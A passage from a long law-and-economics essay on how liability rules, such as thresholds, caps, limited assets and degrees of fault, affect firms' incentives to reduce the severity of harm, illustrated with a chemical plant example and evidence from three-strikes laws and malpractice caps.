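where f(K) is the probability density of the harm at the line. The first term is the dollar saved when the harm is above the line anyway. The second is the small chance that this dollar brings the harm below the line, multiplied by the whole bill the firm then escapes. Full strict liability would make the saving exactly one dollar. A trigger makes it larger if many possible accidents fall close to the line, and smaller if most fall well below it. Under liability for the excess, the saving is just Pr(h > T), which can never be more than a dollar.

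### Marginal deterrence

Writers on criminal law saw the problem with flat penalties long before economists modelled accidents. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, nothing discourages people from committing the worse one whenever they would gain more from it. The economist George Stigler took up the point in 1970 under the name marginal deterrence, observing that a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000.

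Stigler was answering Gary Becker, who in 1968 had given an argument for very severe penalties. Catching offenders is expensive, while a higher fine costs the state little. The state can therefore raise the fine to the most an offender could pay, catch fewer offenders, and keep the expected fine the same for less money. This reasoning leads to the same maximum penalty for every offence if it is applied to all of them.

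*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (Shavell, 1989; published 1992) shows that whether penalties should rise with harm depends on how the state enforces the law. If people can choose among several harmful acts that all carry the same chance of being caught, penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm, to steer those who will offend anyway towards the lesser act. If the state can decide separately how hard to look for each kind of offence, the best penalties are equal, and the state can make the expected penalty rise with harm by searching harder for the worse offenders. In *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* (1989), Shavell found that when one general effort, such as a police patrol, catches offenders of every kind, penalties should start low and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts.

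So the expected penalty can rise with the size of the harm even when the fine is flat, if larger harms are harder to hide. A firm that can hide a small leak but not a large one has some reason to keep leaks small. This does not help with the plant, because an explosion would be noticed whether it did 80 million or 100 million dollars of damage.

A flat maximum penalty can also be right if it deters the act altogether, because marginal deterrence matters only for people who go ahead. But it is hard to be sure that nobody will. Suppose the plant earns 800,000 dollars a year before safety costs. It is worth running with both precautions, at a total cost of 600,000. A flat penalty of 100 million dollars would close it, because the expected penalty of 1 million exceeds its earnings. Under a flat penalty of 50 million, it would run with no precautions and do 1 million dollars of expected harm a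 year to earn 800,000. The larger penalty would be right for an activity that is never worth its risks.

In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) modelled people who choose how much of a harmful activity to do. The state monitors every level of the activity equally but can prosecute and punish each level differently. They found that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. This is in effect an argument for a trigger, but only a low one, since it rests on trivial harms costing more to pursue than it is worth. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may need to rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecuting and punishing.

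*Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution* (Thomas Lionel, 2015) models an offender who commits a basic harm and can pay for precautions that make an aggravated harm less likely. If the state wants offenders to take those precautions, the fine for the basic harm should be less than the offender's total wealth, even when that harm is severe, because an offender who has already lost everything has nothing more to lose if the aggravated harm occurs.

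### Three-strikes laws

*Marginal Deterrence at Work*, which uses data on prison inmates over 50 years, shows that sentences in American states rise with the severity of the offence. It doesn't show how offenders respond to those sentences, because testing that requires a change in the scale of penalties.

Between 1993 and 1995, 24 US states passed or strengthened three-strikes laws, which impose very long prison terms on people convicted repeatedly of serious crimes. Under these laws, someone with two strikes who commits a robbery may face a sentence close to the one for murder, and killing the victim removes a witness. Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, looked for such killings in data for all 50 states from 1970 to 1998. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes in each year, and factors such as age, employment and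 prison population. In states with the laws, homicides were 10 to 12% higher in the short run and 23 to 29% higher in the long run. Other crimes showed little or no increase.

Effects of this size seem too large for laws that most states rarely used. Marvell and Moody reply that homicides are only about 0.6% of violent crimes, so one extra killing in every thousand violent crimes would raise the homicide rate by about 17%. They also acknowledge Shavell's caveat that the argument assumes offenders are equally likely to be caught for either crime. Police solve far more murders than robberies (66% versus 26% of reported cases in 1997), so killing a witness usually makes capture more likely.

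Homicide had already been rising slightly faster in the three-strikes states, although the gap widened sharply when the laws took effect. Without New York, where homicides fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998, the short-run estimate drops to 7 or 8%. The biggest problem is California's estimate, which is close to zero. California had the harshest law and used it most, so it should show the largest increase if flat penalties caused the killings. Marvell and Moody suggest that deterrence and long imprisonment offset the extra killings there, which is possible but hard to check.

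Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis (2002), in *Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy*, repeated the analysis with cities. According to ScienceBlog's *Criminology & Public Policy Study*, they compared 188 cities and found homicide increases of 13 to 14% in the short run and 16 to 24% in the long run. The agreement between the two studies gives only limited confirmation, because both rely on the same wave of laws, and anything else that set the states with those laws apart in the 1990s would affect both results.

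Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, studied individual offenders in California instead. The paper models an offender who succeeds with probability p and can gain H from a violent crime or L from a non-violent one. Failure brings a punishment of P_H or P_L, which the offender feels as a cost g. With θ for the offender's personal cost per unit of severity, violent crime is the better choice if

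p(H − L) > (1 − p)[g(P_H) − g(P_L)] + θ(H − L).

If the two punishments are equal, the middle term is zero and only the offender's own scruples deter him from the worse crime. A higher P_L also makes crime as a whole less attractive. A flat, severe penalty should therefore lead to fewer offences, with a larger share of them violent.

Under California's three-strikes law, a first strike had to be a listed offence, which included burglary but not theft. After that, any felony counted. The second strike doubled the sentence, and the third brought at least 25 years to life, whether or not the crime was violent. A person convicted of burglary and then theft therefore had two strikes, but a person convicted of the same crimes in the reverse order had one. Iyengar compared people with the same past crimes in different orders, before and after the law, using arrest records from Los Angeles, San Francisco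 and San Diego for 1990 to 1999.

Both predictions held. Offenders facing a third strike became 14 percentage points less likely to reoffend within two years, but those who did reoffend were about 9 points more likely to commit a violent crime. Robbery and rape rose as a share of their offences, while burglary and theft fell. Murder did not rise with the other violent crimes. Iyengar attributes this to the death penalty, which kept the punishment for murder above that for other crimes.

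The shift may partly reflect who stopped offending. If the law mainly deterred non-violent offenders, violent crime would make up a larger share of what remained even if nobody switched to it. Iyengar accepts that the data cannot fully separate the two explanations, but finds that more rapes and assaults happened during burglaries and thefts, as one would expect if some offenders had become readier to use force. Helland and Tabarrok's *Does Three Strikes Deter?* compared people convicted of a strike offence with people tried for one but convicted of a lesser offence. By Iyengar's account, it found that the deterrence was concentrated among violent offenders, which fits poorly with the idea that the law deterred only the non-violent.

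Iyengar estimates that the law prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year by reducing the number of people who offended, but added 21,000 by shifting offenders towards violence, so violent crime fell overall. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and its totals extrapolate from three cities to a whole state. The estimates still show that a flat penalty can make the typical offence worse while reducing total harm, if it deters enough people.

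### From offenders to firms

The criminal studies are better evidence for the direction of the effect on firms than for its size. A robber who kills a witness does so deliberately and partly to avoid capture, whereas a firm that leaves out a containment wall does not choose an explosion, and a larger one would not help it escape detection. Many offenders also give little weight to prison time that lies years ahead. A review of imprisonment research, published by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, found that the experimental and quasi-experimental studies mostly showed little deterrence at current levels of punishment.

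Firms have lawyers, insurers and engineers who can work out what a precaution would save, so they may respond more closely than a robber does to how steeply a penalty rises with the harm. But firms also have reasons to limit severity apart from penalties, such as protecting their own staff, equipment and reputation. Neither these considerations nor the homicide estimates show how many firms would skip the wall.

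In motor insurance, by contrast, a trigger can give claimants a reason to increase their medical bills. In American states with no-fault insurance, people injured in a crash claim their medical costs from their own insurer and can sue the other driver for pain and suffering only if the injury passes a threshold. Some states define the threshold by the kind of injury and others by the size of the medical bill, which in Massachusetts must exceed 2,000 dollars. A claimant there with bills of 1,900 dollars could gain the right to sue by attending a few more appointments, and insurers have long complained that claims cluster just above such thresholds.

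This bunching reflects the behaviour of claimants rather than drivers, since no driver can aim for an injury that costs 1,900 dollars to treat. It is therefore weak evidence about precautions, but it shows a practical problem with triggers. With a trigger at 90 million dollars, a firm responsible for an explosion would pay nothing if the damage were valued at 89 million, but 91 million if it were valued at 91 million. Both sides would therefore spend heavily on the valuation. If plaintiffs can often inflate the figure, the firm also gains less from reducing the true harm to just below the trigger.

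### Liability for the excess over a target

Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, propose a rule that has a threshold and still leads to efficient care. They begin with one factory whose smoke does 150 of harm. Precautions costing 15 would reduce the harm by 30, and producing less would reduce it by another 20 but lose 10 in profit. Both steps are worthwhile, so the best level of harm is 100.

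Under strict liability, the factory can do nothing and pay 150, or spend 25 on reducing the harm and pay 100. Under liability for harm above a target of 100, it can do nothing and pay 50, or spend 25 and pay nothing. Under both rules, the factory is 25 better off if it reduces the harm. Subtracting a fixed 100 from the bill makes the factory richer but does not change what it saves by reducing the harm. For the same reason, the firm in the plant example takes both precautions if the target is 20 million dollars.

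A negligence rule would get the factory to take the precautions but not to cut production, so the harm would stay at 120. In an earlier version from 2004, Cooter and Porat call their rule an improved form of negligence. An injurer who behaves well pays nothing, so victims bear the remaining harm and have reason to protect themselves. The court has to know the actual harm and the best attainable harm, but not what care the factory took.

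The second half of the proposal deals with harm that several injurers cause together. An authority can often measure the pollution in a river but not tell which factory released it. Suppose five factories like the one above discharge into the same river, so that the total harm is 750 and the best total is 500. If each paid a fifth of the harm, a factory that cut its own harm by 50 would save only 10, less than the 25 the cut costs, so none would act. Cooter and Porat would instead make every factory pay the whole excess over 500. Each then saves the full 50 by cutting its own pollution, whatever the others do. All five cut back, the total falls to 500, and none owes anything.

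They point to a Florida tax on farmers near the Everglades as a partial precedent. The tax started at $24.89 an acre and rose in steps to as much as $35, but farmers could escape the increases if phosphorus from the whole basin fell by more than 25%. Each farmer's bill depended on what all of them did, as under the proposed rule. But the tax was a set amount per acre rather than the value of the damage above the target, so in that respect it was closer to a flat penalty.

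The rule has a problem with rare accidents that it does not have with steady pollution. If the plant's target is 20 million dollars per accident, a firm with the wall and the drills owes nothing when an accident happens, so it has no reason to make accidents rarer. Inspections that halved the chance of an accident would be worth up to 100,000 dollars a year to society but nothing to the firm. If the target is instead set for each year's total harm, at the expected 200,000 dollars, a 20 million dollar accident would cost the firm 19.8 million. This restores the incentive to prevent accidents but is almost the same as strict liability. The rule can therefore ensure that firms taking proper precautions pay nothing only where harm is steady enough to predict.

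The target can be wrong. If it is too lenient, injurers meet it and stop. With a target of 50 million dollars, the plant's owner would build the wall and skip the drills. If the target is too strict, each injurer acting alone still takes the right care, because reducing harm further would cost the injurer more than it saved, but the injurer pays for harm that was not excessive. Cooter and Porat suggest an authority could start with a lenient target and tighten it each year until firms prefer to pay. That could work for a river, but an authority that sees one explosion in a century would have no basis for adjusting the target.

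Cooter and Porat also claim that random errors in measuring the harm do not distort incentives if the errors average zero. This claim is doubtful because the injurer's payment never falls below zero. If the measured harm exceeds the target only half the time because of luck or error, one dollar less harm saves the injurer about 50 cents on average. At that rate, the wall and the drills save the plant's owner only as much as they cost.

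Collusion among the factories is harmless when the target is right, and may even help, since they have reason to correct one another's mistakes. It is wasteful when the target is too strict. Suppose five factories each cause the best level of harm, 100, but the authority sets the target at 400. Each then owes 100, for a total of 500. They could avoid paying this by jointly cutting the harm from 500 to 400, so they would be willing to spend up to 500 to prevent 100 of harm. The rule also attracts too many factories, because each still causes 100 of harm that it never pays for. Cooter and Porat would charge each factory a separate tax of 100 for operating.

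Insolvency weakens every liability rule, but it affects this one sooner because each injurer must be able to pay for everyone's excess. If all five factories ignored the target, each would owe 250, although it had caused only 50 of the excess. A factory that expects to go bankrupt anyway may stop controlling its pollution, which raises the bill for the others. Cooter and Porat suggest relaxing the target when one injurer's failure is unavoidable, so that the rest do not pay for it. The authority could do this fairly only if it knew how much of the pollution came from the failing factory, but the rule is meant for cases in which it cannot find that out.

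## Damage caps and defendants who cannot pay

Insolvency also weakens ordinary strict liability. If the most an injurer can pay is t, its payment after an accident is

D(h) = h if h is t or less, and t if h is more than t.

Once the harm from an accident exceeds what the injurer can pay, further harm adds nothing to the injurer's liability, so a graded rule works like a flat penalty. Lawyers call such an injurer judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that large businesses can be judgment-proof too. A fire can do more harm than a hotel or nightclub is worth, and an oil spill or a drug with dangerous side effects could bankrupt a big company.

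A legal cap has the same effect. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, cite the American Oil Pollution Act of 1990. When they wrote in the mid-2000s, the owner of a large tanker owed at most the greater of $10 million or $1,200 per gross ton of ship. The limit rose with the size of the ship but not with the size of the spill.

### Assets and prevention

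In Shavell's model, care reduces the probability of an accident, but the loss is fixed. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it loses everything either way. It therefore compares the cost of care with the reduction in its own expected payment, which is smaller than the reduction in expected harm.

In the earlier example, an accident costs 100, and moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability of an accident from 15% to 10%. Under strict liability, an injurer with assets of 50 expects to pay 7.5 without care and 5 with it. Care saves the injurer only 2.5, which is less than its cost, so the injurer takes none. Under negligence, taking care ends the injurer's liability and saves the full 7.5, so the injurer takes care. In this example, strict liability induces moderate care only if the injurer has assets of at least 60, while negligence requires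 only 20.

Shavell proves that under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and those with more assets take more. Under negligence, injurers take full due care once their assets reach a certain level, which is lower than the harm they might cause. But neither rule stops them from taking up activities that do more harm than good. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the most it can lose is $100 million.

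Shavell shows that injurers with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that victims would otherwise bear. An injurer who cares only about expected costs buys no cover, and one who dislikes risk buys it only if their assets exceed a critical level.

An insurer can check whether a plant has a containment wall and charge less if it does, but it cannot easily tell how well the staff practise for emergencies, so a fully insured firm gains nothing by running good drills. Compulsory insurance, which Shavell (2005) examines as a remedy in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, can therefore improve care or weaken it, depending on what insurers can observe.

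### A plant owner with 35 million dollars

Shavell's model cannot show how limited assets affect severity because it treats the loss as fixed. Suppose the owner of the plant has $35 million. The table gives the firm's yearly cost of care plus its expected payments, under strict liability and under a negligence standard that requires only the wall.

| Precautions | Harm if an accident happens | Firm's cost, strict liability | Firm's cost, negligence |
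|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 million | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Drills only | 80 million | 450,000 | 450,000 |
| Wall only | 40 million | 650,000 | 300,000 |
| Both | 20 million | 600,000 | 400,000 |

Under strict liability, the firm buys neither the drills nor the wall. Either one alone would leave the harm above 35 million dollars, so the firm would still lose everything in an accident, on top of what it paid for the precaution. With both, it could pay for the remaining harm in full, but its yearly cost would rise from 350,000 dollars to 600,000.

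Dari Mattiacci and de Geest explain that an injurer who can control the size of the harm in effect chooses whether to be judgment-proof. If it chooses to stay solvent, it pays for all the harm and so takes the best care. If not, it pays t after every accident, and further spending on severity is wasted from its point of view. With x* for the cost of the best care, it takes that care under strict liability only if

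t ≥ h(x*) + x*/p.

The best care for the plant costs 400,000 dollars a year and limits the harm from an accident to 20 million dollars, so the firm will choose it only if its assets are at least 20 million plus 400,000 divided by 0.01, or 60 million dollars. A firm with 59 million could pay for a 20 million dollar accident almost three times over but would still leave the plant unprotected. By contrast, when care affects only the probability of an accident, a small shortfall in assets leads to a small shortfall in care, provided the injurer can adjust its care gradually.

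Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care owes nothing for the remaining harm, so the condition is only

t ≥ x*/p,

where x* is now the cost of meeting the standard. The wall costs 300,000 dollars a year, so the firm needs 30 million. With 35 million it builds the wall, because 300,000 dollars is less than the 350,000 it would otherwise expect to pay. With 25 million it would expect to pay only 250,000, so negligence fails too.

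Even with 35 million dollars, the firm has only a slim incentive to build the wall. If it thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that a court will overlook the missing wall, its expected payment falls below 300,000 dollars and it does not build. A firm that could pay full damages would build the wall even if it expected to escape liability two times in three.

The better rule for the plant therefore depends on the firm's assets. Below 30 million dollars, the firm takes no precautions under either rule. Between 30 and 60 million, negligence is better because it leads the firm to build the wall, while under strict liability the firm does nothing. Above 60 million, strict liability is better because it leads the firm to also run the drills, which the court cannot see.

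These jumps are less sharp when chance also affects the size of the harm. A precaution that reduces the harm from every accident by one dollar then saves the firm, on average, Pr(h < t) dollars per accident, where Pr(h < t) is the probability that the harm is small enough for the firm to pay in full. A firm that could cover most of its likely accidents therefore still has most of the normal incentive to make them less severe, but liability gives it no incentive to reduce the part of a catastrophic loss that exceeds its assets.

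### Caps compared with lower damages

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who sometimes escape a lawsuit. Earlier economists often treated the two as the same problem, since both pay less than the harm on average. If victims sue only some of the time, expected liability falls by a constant percentage, but it still rises with every increase in harm.

In the plant example, suppose that victims sue 55% of the time and the firm has ample funds. Doing nothing costs the firm 550,000 dollars a year and taking both precautions costs 510,000, so it takes both. Now suppose that victims always sue but the law caps damages at 55 million dollars. Doing nothing still costs 550,000 dollars, but taking both precautions now costs 600,000, because the remaining harm of 20 million is below the cap and the firm would have to pay for all of it. The firm therefore does nothing.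 Its expected damages without precautions are the same in both cases, but under the cap, taking both precautions reduces those damages by less than the precautions cost.

Multiplying damages, Shavell's remedy for missing lawsuits, makes matters worse when a firm can choose whether to be judgment-proof. If the court doubled every award, a plant with both precautions would cost the firm 800,000 dollars a year. A firm with 70 million dollars, which would have taken both precautions under ordinary damages, would now pay less by taking neither and risking its 70 million.

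### Prevention in place of mitigation

So far the firm could only reduce severity. Suppose it can also buy the inspections described earlier, which cost 200,000 dollars a year and halve the chance of an accident. Society does best if the firm builds the wall, runs the drills and skips the inspections. The table shows the firm's yearly cost under strict liability.

| Firm's assets | Nothing | Inspections only | Wall and drills | Firm's choice |
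|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 350,000 | 375,000 | 600,000 | Nothing |
| 50 million | 500,000 | 450,000 | 600,000 | Inspections |
| 70 million | 700,000 | 550,000 | 600,000 | Inspections |
| 90 million | 900,000 | 650,000 | 600,000 | Wall and drills |

If the firm has between 40 and 80 million dollars in assets, it spends money to make accidents rarer but not to make them less harmful. Accidents happen half as often as they would with the wall and the drills, but each does 100 million dollars of harm instead of 20 million. With 70 million dollars in assets, the firm would have protected the plant if inspections had not been available.

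Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004) call this a substitution effect in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* When an injurer spends less on mitigation, victims bear much of the extra harm, but prevention still protects the injurer's own assets. The injurer will spend too much on prevention if its assets exceed the harm that would remain after the best mitigation but are not large enough to make it choose to stay solvent. For the plant, that remaining harm is 20 million dollars. The range of assets that leads to this overspending starts at 40 million dollars rather than 20 million because the firm must buy all of the inspections or none.

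Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also explain a different source of excessive prevention, which T. R. Beard identified in 1990. If an injurer pays for care out of the same funds that victims would later collect, each dollar it spends on care leaves a dollar less for them. An injurer that cannot pay the full harm then expects a total cost of

x + p(x)(t − x).

When an injurer cannot pay for the full harm, its spending on care is partly subsidized, because it would have lost that money anyway if an accident happened. If its assets nearly cover the harm, this subsidy can lead it to take more care than is optimal. There is no subsidy when care takes effort rather than money, or under a statutory cap, because spending on care does not lower the cap.

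The subsidy never leads to too much mitigation. If care reduces only the severity of harm, p is constant and the injurer's cost becomes pt + (1 − p)x. A dollar of mitigation costs the injurer 1 − p dollars and does not reduce its liability, so it still spends nothing. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of an injurer with assets of 100. If less mitigation raises the harm from 120 to 240 while the probability stays at 10%, the expected harm rises from 12 to 24, but the injurer's expected payment stays at 10. If less prevention instead raises the probability from 10% to 20% while the harm stays at 120, the expected harm rises by the same amount, but the injurer's expected payment rises from 10 to 20, so it bears 10 of the additional 12.

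For rare accidents, the subsidy is small, about one cent per dollar of care at a 1% annual probability. The substitution effect does not depend on the subsidy, so it seems the more serious concern for activities that could cause disasters. A regulator who saw a poorly funded firm spending heavily on safety might wrongly conclude that liability was working.

Some measures, such as driving more slowly, reduce both the probability and the severity of harm. An injurer with enough assets chooses the best level of care, but its care drops abruptly if its assets fall below a certain amount. The subsidy can still cause excessive care with such measures, but only if, at the best level of care, one more dollar spent on care reduces the harm by less than a dollar. Measures that sharply reduce severity don't meet this condition, so the subsidy doesn't cause excessive care with them.

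### Which damages to award

Dari Mattiacci and de Geest recommend negligence for all four kinds of precaution, but with different damages.

| What care reduces | Injurer's care under strict liability when assets are limited | Recommended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability only | Too little | Negligence, with damages equal to the average harm |
| Severity only | The best level or none | Negligence, with damages equal to the actual harm |
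| Both, through one measure | The best level or too little | Negligence, with damages equal to the actual harm |
| Each, through a separate measure | The best level of both, or no mitigation with too little, enough or too much prevention | Negligence, with damages equal to the actual harm |

Awarding the average harm instead of the actual harm helps when luck alone determines how bad an accident is. Suppose half of all accidents do 20 million dollars of harm, half do 180 million, and the firm has 120 million. If courts award the actual harm, the firm pays 20 million or 120 million, an average of 70 million, although the average harm is 100 million. If they always award 100 million, the firm can pay every time and has the right incentive to prevent accidents. Punitive damages after the milder accidents could achieve the same result, but the court would need to know the firm's assets and the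 whole distribution of harm. Neither method works unless the firm can afford to pay the average harm.

Where care affects severity, awarding average damages would remove the reward for mitigation, as any fixed award does. J. Boyd and D. E. Ingberman proposed in 1994 that courts instead award less than the full harm, so that staying solvent costs less. Liability only for harm above a target does this. If the plant's owner owed only the harm above 20 million dollars, taking both precautions would cost it 400,000 dollars a year, and it would need assets of 40 million dollars, instead of 60 million, to choose them. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest prefer negligence because it relieves only careful injurers, whereas a general discount can also benefit careless ones.

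Their recommendation assumes that courts can observe all the relevant care. At the plant, the discount leads the firm to run the drills, whereas a negligence standard that covers only the wall would not. But the discount also has the fault described earlier, since a firm whose accidents never exceed the target has no reason to make them rarer.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that negligence's advantage over strict liability can disappear or even reverse if negligent injurers pay only for the harm that due care would have prevented. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, also finds that strict liability can lead to more care when care costs money rather than effort. Limiting damages to the preventable harm makes no difference to the plant's owner with 35 million dollars, because the missing wall accounts for 60 million dollars of harm, more than the firm can pay. Without the wall,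 the firm still expects to lose 350,000 dollars a year.

### Standards that injurers can afford to meet

If an injurer would rather risk bankruptcy than meet the standard of due care, a court can sometimes induce more care by lowering the standard. Ganuza and Gómez (2008), in *Realistic Standards*, show that the best standard is the ideal level of care or the highest level the injurer would choose to meet, whichever is lower.

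*Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (2003), a working paper, gives an example in which a court prevents more accidents by requiring less care. Care of level x lowers the chance of an accident from certainty to 1 − x and costs −ln(1 − x). If the harm is 10, the ideal level of care lowers the chance to 10% and costs about 2.3. If the court requires that level, an injurer with assets of 2 will not comply. It will instead spend 0.69 on care, which leaves a 50% chance of an accident and expected damages of 1, for a total of 1.69. If the court requires care that costs just under 1.69, the injurer will comply, and the chance of an accident will fall from 50% to about 18%.

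When care affects only severity, an injurer will meet a standard that costs up to pt, its expected payment if it does nothing. For the plant's owner with 35 million dollars, that is 350,000 dollars a year. The owner would build a wall if the standard required only that, but would ignore a standard that required both the wall and the drills, which would cost 400,000 dollars. If a court could observe the drills and insisted on them, the plant would therefore have neither.

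With 25 million dollars, the firm will spend at most 250,000 a year, so it ignores a standard that requires the full wall. Suppose a lower wall would cost 200,000 dollars a year and reduce the harm an accident does from 100 million dollars to 55 million. If the court required only the lower wall, the firm would build it, and society's yearly cost would fall from 1 million dollars to 750,000. The full wall would reduce that cost to 700,000, but no negligence standard could make this firm build it.

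When a single standard applies to many injurers, lowering it leads more of the poorer ones to comply but lets richer ones take less care. In a working paper, Ganuza and Gómez compare two populations whose members have assets of 0.4, 2 or 4. In the first, 70% have the middle amount, and the best standard is one that they can meet. In the second, 74% have the lowest amount and only 1% the middle amount. This population is poorer on average, but its best standard is higher, and only the richest will meet it. This is because lowering the standard to suit the middle group would gain little, and a standard low enough for the poorest would achieve too little.

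The clearest objection is that firms can change their assets. Ganuza and Gómez accept in the working paper that a standard that is lower for poorer firms would encourage firms to put dangerous work in an underfunded subsidiary or hand it to a small contractor. But in *Soft Negligence Standards and the Strategic Choice of Firm Size* (2011), they find that softer standards still do better than ideal ones when firms choose their own assets, and encourage firms to be larger. This makes sense if the standard does not depend on the individual firm's wealth. A firm that expects to meet the standard also expects to owe nothing after an accident, so it has less reason to shield its assets.

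Shavell's remedies apply to the firm and leave the liability standard unchanged. Lawmakers could require a minimum level of assets, though this might exclude a chemical company that could easily pay its expected loss of 100,000 dollars a year but not the several million dollars its worst accident would cost. They could also make parent companies liable, which helps if the parent has money and can control the subsidiary. A regulator can require a precaution, such as a wall, before an accident happens, whatever the firm is worth. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worthwhile, and a firm that complies still does not pay for the remaining harm.

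### Caps on malpractice damages

Much of the evidence on how caps affect behaviour comes from American medicine. Many states cap the non-economic damages that malpractice patients can recover for pain and suffering, but not their compensation for medical costs and lost earnings. Marginal liability is therefore lower above the cap, but not zero. A cap that is not adjusted for inflation also tightens as prices rise. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) calculated that California's cap of 250,000 dollars would have needed to be 1.257 million dollars by the end of 2021 to keep its purchasing power.

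Doctors usually have insurance, so they seldom pay the last dollar of an award themselves. They have more to fear from the lawsuit itself, which takes time and can damage their reputation. Caps may affect doctors mainly by making cases less profitable to bring. If so, a cap works more like a lower chance of being sued than like bankruptcy, where causing more harm does not increase what a firm pays.

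Currie and MacLeod's *First Do No Harm?* (2008) used records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001 to study the effects of changes in state liability laws. Caps on non-economic damages increased both complications of labour and the use of procedures such as caesarean sections. These results suggest that liability had been discouraging some unnecessary operations, which expose mothers to additional risk. If doctors had performed unnecessary caesareans mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, caps should have reduced them.

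Limits on joint and several liability had the opposite effect, reducing complications and procedures. Joint and several liability lets a patient collect the whole award from any responsible party, often the richest. Limiting it can leave the doctor who made the mistake with more of the bill. Both results therefore fit the view that doctors take more care when they bear more of the cost.

The finding on complications is less certain than the finding on procedures. Healthcare Economist's *Tort reform and birth outcomes* (2008) notes that caps increased complications only in some versions of the analysis, and that the reforms had less effect in high-risk births, where doctors have less choice about treatment. Currie and MacLeod's 2006 draft found little consistent evidence of effects on infants' health. The study therefore provides more evidence about how often something went wrong than about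 how severe the harm was.

In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) compared changes in hospital safety in five states that adopted damage caps between 2003 and 2005 with changes in other states. They measured safety using Patient Safety Indicators, which a federal health agency developed to track adverse events. According to the paper's abstract, which Public Citizen reproduces, they found consistent evidence that safety generally fell after the reforms.

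These indicators count preventable injuries but don't measure how severe each one is. The nearest thing to evidence on severity comes from Black's research, which found that injuries rose after the reforms but deaths did not, according to the trade publisher Relias Media. The additional injuries may have been mostly mild, or deaths in hospital may have too many other causes for a small change to be visible. The most severe injuries are also the least frequent, and UCLA's researchers note that studies of infrequent events may need to pool patients and outcomes to detect any effect.

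Frakes and Jena reached a different conclusion in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* They studied the effects of damage caps and similar reforms, using hospital records for 1979 to 2005 and health surveys for 1987 to 2008, and estimated that liability plays at most a modest role in improving care. Their measures included deaths after heart attacks and other selected conditions, avoidable hospital admissions, cancer screening and injuries to mothers in childbirth. They may disagree with Zabinski and Black partly because the two studies measured different things, since a cap could make surgical errors more common without affecting cancer screening. That explains less of their disagreement with Currie and MacLeod, who also looked at harm to mothers.

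## Degrees of fault

Lawyers distinguish several grades of fault, although neither a cap on liability nor ordinary compensation depends on how careless the injurer was. Slight negligence is a small lapse in care, such as a moment's inattention, that careful people occasionally commit. Ordinary negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take, and gross negligence is an extreme departure from that care. Recklessness means going ahead despite knowing of a serious and unjustified risk. Intent means acting to cause the harm, or knowing that it is practically certain to follow.

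For ordinary compensation, it matters whether a person failed to take due care, but not how badly they failed. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, observe that a person found liable usually owes all the damages they caused. Suppose one plant owner overlooks a crack in its containment wall for a week, while another knowingly leaves a crack for years to save on repairs. If each crack adds 60 million dollars to the harm from an explosion, each owner owes 60 million for it.

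This does not in itself weaken deterrence, though it may seem unfair. An omission usually looks worse the cheaper the precaution was and the more harm it would have prevented. If repairs costing 10,000 dollars a year prevent 600,000 dollars of expected harm, an owner who must pay full damages saves sixty dollars in expected liability for each dollar spent on repairs. The 300,000-dollar wall in the earlier example saves only two dollars for each dollar spent. Full damages therefore already give injurers the strongest reason to avoid their worst omissions, and an extra penalty for grave fault matters mainly where ordinary damages fall short of the harm or the injurer wants to do harm.

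### Liability only for serious fault

Some rules impose liability only when fault reaches gross negligence or recklessness. Illinois SB 3444, a bill on frontier AI developers, sets the threshold at recklessness. Under such rules, liability still jumps abruptly, but at a lower level of care than under ordinary negligence.

An injurer that has done just enough to avoid a finding of gross negligence gains nothing by taking the further precautions that due care requires. If courts treat a missing wall as ordinary negligence, the plant's owner will build no wall and run no drills, and an explosion will cause $100 million in harm. If courts treat a complete lack of precautions as gross negligence but accept any serious effort, the owner will run drills, at $100,000 a year, and keep records to prove it. An explosion will still cause $80 million in harm.

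The size of the possible harm can still affect what counts as gross. Suppose a court called an omission gross if the precaution would have prevented at least five times its cost in expected harm. The wall and the drills each prevent twice their cost, so the firm could leave out both. If the plant could do three times as much damage and the precautions still cost the same, each would prevent six times its cost, and the court would require them. But the firm could still leave out a 300,000-dollar wall that would have prevented almost 1.5 million dollars of expected harm a year, because that is just under five times the wall's cost.

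Courts have no such ratio to apply. In some criminal trials, jurors must separate ordinary recklessness from the extreme recklessness that makes a killing murder. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) compares them to people asked which women in a line of 100, arranged by height, are "tall". Without knowing why they are being asked, one person might pick the tallest 10% and another the tallest 40%. Jurors deciding whether negligence was gross have a similar problem.

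If a firm is unsure whether a court would consider it grossly negligent to omit the wall, it will build the wall only if it puts the chance above 30%, or above 50% if damages cover only the harm that the wall would have prevented.

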